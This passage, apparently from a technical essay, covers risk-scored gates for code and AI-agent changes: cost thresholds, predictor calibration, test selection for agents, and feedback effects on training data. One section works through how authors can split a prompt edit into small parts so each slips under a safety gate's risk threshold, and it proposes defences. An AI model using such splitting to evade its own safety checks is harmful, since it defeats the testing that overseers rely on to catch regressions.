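Let p be the probability that a change is harmful, L the cost of a missed regression, c the cost of a full test (including the delay), and d the share of regressions the test finds. Releasing the change without the full test has an expected cost of pL. Holding it costs c, plus p(1 − d)L for regressions that the test misses. Holding is cheaper when

c + p(1 − d)L < pL, or p > c/(dL).

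If a full test costs $500 and finds 80 percent of regressions, and a missed regression costs $20,000, the threshold is 500/16,000 = 3.1 percent. Only the two highest of the four groups in the table are above this, so the team should hold about 10 percent of its changes. If a missed regression costs $50,000, the threshold falls to 1.25 percent and the team should hold the top half. At $1 million it falls to 0.06 percent, so the team should fully test every change and use the score only to decide which to test first.

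A team deciding whether to widen the gate has to look at the risk of the changes it would add, not the average of everything held. Widening the gate from the riskiest tenth of changes to the riskiest half adds 160 changes, each with a 2.8 percent chance of being harmful. That is below the 3.1 percent threshold, so testing all of them would cost more than it saves. The average for the whole top half is 3.4 percent, which is above the threshold only because it includes the riskiest tenth.

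A team that can run only 40 full tests can skip this calculation and test the 40 changes with the highest scores. It still needs the costs to decide whether to pay for more tests.

### Does a score of 20 percent come true one time in five?

A cost threshold works only if the scores are real probabilities. A predictor is *calibrated* if about 20 percent of the changes it scores at 20 percent turn out to be harmful, and likewise for every other score. Shahini, Bartel and Pohl measured this for three predictors of harmful code changes in *On the calibration of Just-in-time Defect Prediction* (2025). They grouped changes with similar scores, took the gap between each group's average score and its actual share of harmful changes, and averaged the gaps, weighted by group size.

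| Predictor | Average gap, OpenStack | Average gap, Qt |
|---|---:|---:|
| DeepJIT (neural network) | 35 points | 33 points |
| CodeBERT4JIT (language model) | 12 points | 8 points |
| LApredict (lines added only) | 9 points | 3 points |

DeepJIT's scores were mostly far too high. The usual correction, Platt scaling, converts the raw score q, in log-odds, to the probability 1/(1 + e^−(αq + β)). The team chooses α and β to fit labelled changes that it didn't use for training. This cut DeepJIT's average gap to 2 points on both projects. A simpler correction, temperature scaling, only divides q by a constant, and it slightly increased the gap. Division can't move a score across 50 percent, so it can't correct a predictor that rates most harmless changes above 50 percent.

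After Platt scaling, nearly all of DeepJIT's scores were below 50 percent. Few changes should score higher, because only 8 percent of the Qt changes and 13 percent of the OpenStack changes were defective. The usual threshold of 50 percent would therefore flag almost nothing, which Shahini and colleagues consider a complication, but it is better to lower the threshold.

A predictor can be well calibrated and still not be useful. If 8 percent of Qt changes are defective, a predictor that gives every change a score of 8 percent is perfectly calibrated but can't rank the changes by risk. LApredict's scores on Qt had a small average gap from the observed defect rates, yet at a threshold of 0.5 it flagged only 2.4 percent of the defective changes. High scores matter most, but they are rare, so errors in them may barely change the average gap.

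Small teams will have trouble even checking calibration. If 8 of 40 changes scored at 20 percent prove harmful, the 95 percent interval for the true rate runs from about 9 to 36 percent. A team that always holds back the highest-scoring tenth of changes can manage without calibration, because calibrating with Platt scaling normally leaves their order unchanged.

### Counting the effort of a review

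The cost formula assumes that every review takes the same effort. For code, researchers often use *effort-aware* evaluation, such as the earlier count of harmful changes found by reading 20 percent of the changed lines. Shahini and colleagues describe a common method that ranks changes by their probability of a defect divided by their number of lines.

This led to a dispute about whether training a model is worthwhile. In 2016, Yang and colleagues reported that simple unsupervised rankings, such as smallest change first, often did better than trained models on that 20 percent measure. Fu and Menzies repeated the analysis in 2017 and found that the simple rankings varied a lot in quality, so a team needs some labels to choose a good one. When they compared results project by project, the trained models did better. Huang, Xia and Lo then pointed out that smallest-first ranking makes reviewers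 open many more changes and gives them many false alarms early on.

Much of the disagreement comes down to the cost of starting a review. In the earlier choice between one 200-line change with a 60 percent chance of being harmful and ten 20-line changes with a 10 percent chance each, the small changes won because only reading time counted. Now add a fixed cost for each change, equal to reading k lines. The two options are equally good when

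0.6/(200 + k) = 0.1/(20 + k),

which gives k = 16. If getting to know a change takes longer than reading 16 lines, the large change is the better use of time. A safety suite has such a high fixed cost that smallest-first ranking has little to recommend it for AI systems.

### Choosing which tests to run

A risk score can also set the amount of testing, and even an imperfect score can save a lot of computing. *Raise or Check?* (Kato, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) tested this for fuzzing, which feeds a program malformed input to make it crash. Its model estimated whether a day's code changes had introduced a vulnerability, which was true of only 2.3 percent of days in the 15 projects studied. The model's ROC-AUC was a moderate 0.74. In a simulation, the best method of allocating extra fuzzing took 92 sessions per vulnerability found, compared with 172 for a rule based on the median number of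 sessions that past vulnerabilities had needed.

For AI systems, it would help to know which tests a change is likely to break. Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026), in *CASPER*, tried to predict this for a coding agent with 500 test tasks:

1. Run every task on the old version and record the agent's steps.
2. Put the tasks into groups of 5 to 19 in which the agent behaved similarly and mostly passed or mostly failed.
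3. After a change, run one to four tasks from each group on the new version.
4. Compare the failures and the agent's behaviour with the old version, and rank the groups by how likely they are to have got worse.

The CASPER evaluation covered two prompt changes and two model changes. One prompt change raised the share of tasks solved from 37.8 to 62.4 percent, but 12 of the 60 groups got worse. CASPER found the worsened groups 8 to 49 percent more efficiently than checking groups in random order, measured by the area under the curve of worsened groups found against groups checked.

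That comparison favors CASPER. For each change, Muse and colleagues reported the best of 12 variants, chosen using the test results. On one model change, with three tasks per group, the worst variant did worse than random order (0.37 against 0.41). Random order also ignores the results of tasks already run, so ranking groups by their new failures would have been a fairer baseline. Running four tasks per group means running 42 to 48 percent of the full suite. CASPER also has to run the changed system first, so it isn't strictly a forecast, and it measured coding success, not safety.

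A team can instead run a smaller set of tests that represents the whole suite. She and Lin (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, studied a data-analysis agent with tens of thousands of monthly users. Its 519-question test took about three hours, and they had 574 past runs. They used the first half to estimate how hard each question was, with the model

P(pass) = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − β)),

where θ is the ability of the agent version and β is the difficulty of the question. To choose 200 questions, they sorted all 519 by difficulty, divided them into 200 groups and took the middle question from each. They then compared several methods on the later runs:

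| Method, running 200 of 519 questions | Average error in the full score |
|---|---:|
| Random questions | 1.79 points |
| Fixed set chosen by difficulty | 1.40 points |
| Adaptive: each answer helps choose the next question | 1.03 points |

She and Lin deployed the fixed sets even though the adaptive method was more accurate. Fixed sets are simpler to run, and because every version answers the same questions, developers can compare versions question by question. On five other families of agents, the fixed set had an average error of 1.47 points, compared with 1.86 for random questions. She and Lin recommend recalibrating after major changes and periodically running the full test.

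A reduced test set can estimate the average score accurately and still miss a regression that a safety gate needs to catch. If a change breaks only two of the 519 questions, a random set of 200 will miss both 38 percent of the time. She and Lin did not measure missed regressions or wrong release decisions. They tested a shortcut that reuses old results for questions the agent almost always passes or fails. It was less accurate than the other methods, and it would be especially dangerous for safety tests, because a new regression may well appear in a request that the old version always handled safely. A team can use a reduced set for general quality but should keep every test for severe harms.

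### Why developers ignore warnings

Cisco put a predictor into the development process of one of its products, and *Online Defect Prediction for Imbalanced Data* describes the difficulties. At the predictor's initial precision, more than four in five warnings would have been false, and developers who see that many false alarms are likely to ignore all the warnings. Better methods raised the precision, but it was still relatively low. The researchers also generated explanations for the predictions, but some explanations made no sense or gave developers nothing to act on. They concluded that such explanations need to be filtered out and that developers need better reasons to believe the predictions.

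Google had earlier flagged bug-prone files during code review and saw no identifiable change in how developers worked. The Cisco paper points out that Google's predictions came without explanations, which made them hard to act on. For example, a developer warned only that a file has had many bugs still doesn't know what to do differently.

Meta's gate has far lower precision than Cisco's predictor, yet Meta has kept expanding its use, probably in part because the alternative was a freeze that blocked everybody. Even a gate with many false alarms gave developers more freedom. Meta also preferred features that developers could understand and act on, and the warning lists the reasons for the score and ways to reduce it. An AI team could attach a specific test to each warning. A warning such as "This edit removes the confirmation step, so run the 40 deletion tests" is much more useful than a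 risk score of 7 percent alone.

### How a gate distorts the data

Once a team starts holding changes, the gate affects the next predictor's training data. Suppose the team in the earlier example holds 40 changes, finds two harmful ones and repairs them before release. No incident follows, so the waiting-time scheme labels all 40 "clean", and the next predictor learns to treat the features that triggered the gate as safe. Leaving out the 40 changes also distorts the data. Few of the remaining 360 resemble the held changes, and only 1.7 percent are harmful, compared with 2 percent of all 400.

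The team should save each change as the author first submitted it and label that version from its test results. The record will then include the harmful changes that the tests can detect, even if they were later revised or abandoned. But if the team holds a change and then abandons it, nobody will learn whether it would have caused a failure that appears only in real use.

Authors may also adapt their changes to pass the gate. Suppose a 400-word prompt edit scores 5 percent and the predictor gives the logarithm of the word count a weight of 0.4. Splitting the edit into ten parts of 40 words lowers the log-odds of each by 0.4 × ln 10 = 0.92, which reduces each score to about 2 percent. Every part then passes a 3.1 percent threshold, although the final prompt is the same. Meta's language models take the author's title and test plan as input, so a reassuring description might also lower the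 score.

No one seems to have measured how often people split changes to evade the risk score. Splitting a change can also be good practice because it makes the cause of a failure easier to find. To guard against evasion, the team can score the total difference from the last fully tested version as well as each edit. It can also extract features for the score from the prompt and permissions that the harness uses instead of from the author's description.

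Random checks help with both problems. The team could release a random tenth of the changes it would otherwise hold and give each one ten times the weight when retraining the predictor. In the example, that is 4 of the 40 each quarter. On average, this lets through 0.18 regressions that the full test would have caught, which cost about $3,600, and saves $2,000 in testing. The net cost of about $1,600 may be acceptable for ordinary failures. But if each regression costs $1 million, the same policy has an expected cost of nearly $180,000 a quarter, and if regressions could harm people, it would be hard to justify whatever the dollar figures.

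For severe harms, the team should fully test the random sample before releasing it. The team already tests the held changes, so it should draw the sample from the 360 that the gate would let through. Testing 36 of them costs $18,000 a quarter and finds 0.46 regressions on average. At $20,000 per regression, this saves about $9,200, so the information has a net cost of nearly $9,000 a quarter. If a regression costs $1 million, testing the sample saves far more than it costs, but by the earlier formula so does fully testing all 360.

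Such a sample would turn up no regressions in about 62 percent of quarters, so the team would need several years of results to estimate how many harmful changes the gate misses. The full test also can't reveal failures that occur only in real use. To look for those, the team can first release a change to a small group of users or give the agent read-only access. That limits the damage, but it also reduces the chance of seeing a rare failure before the full release.
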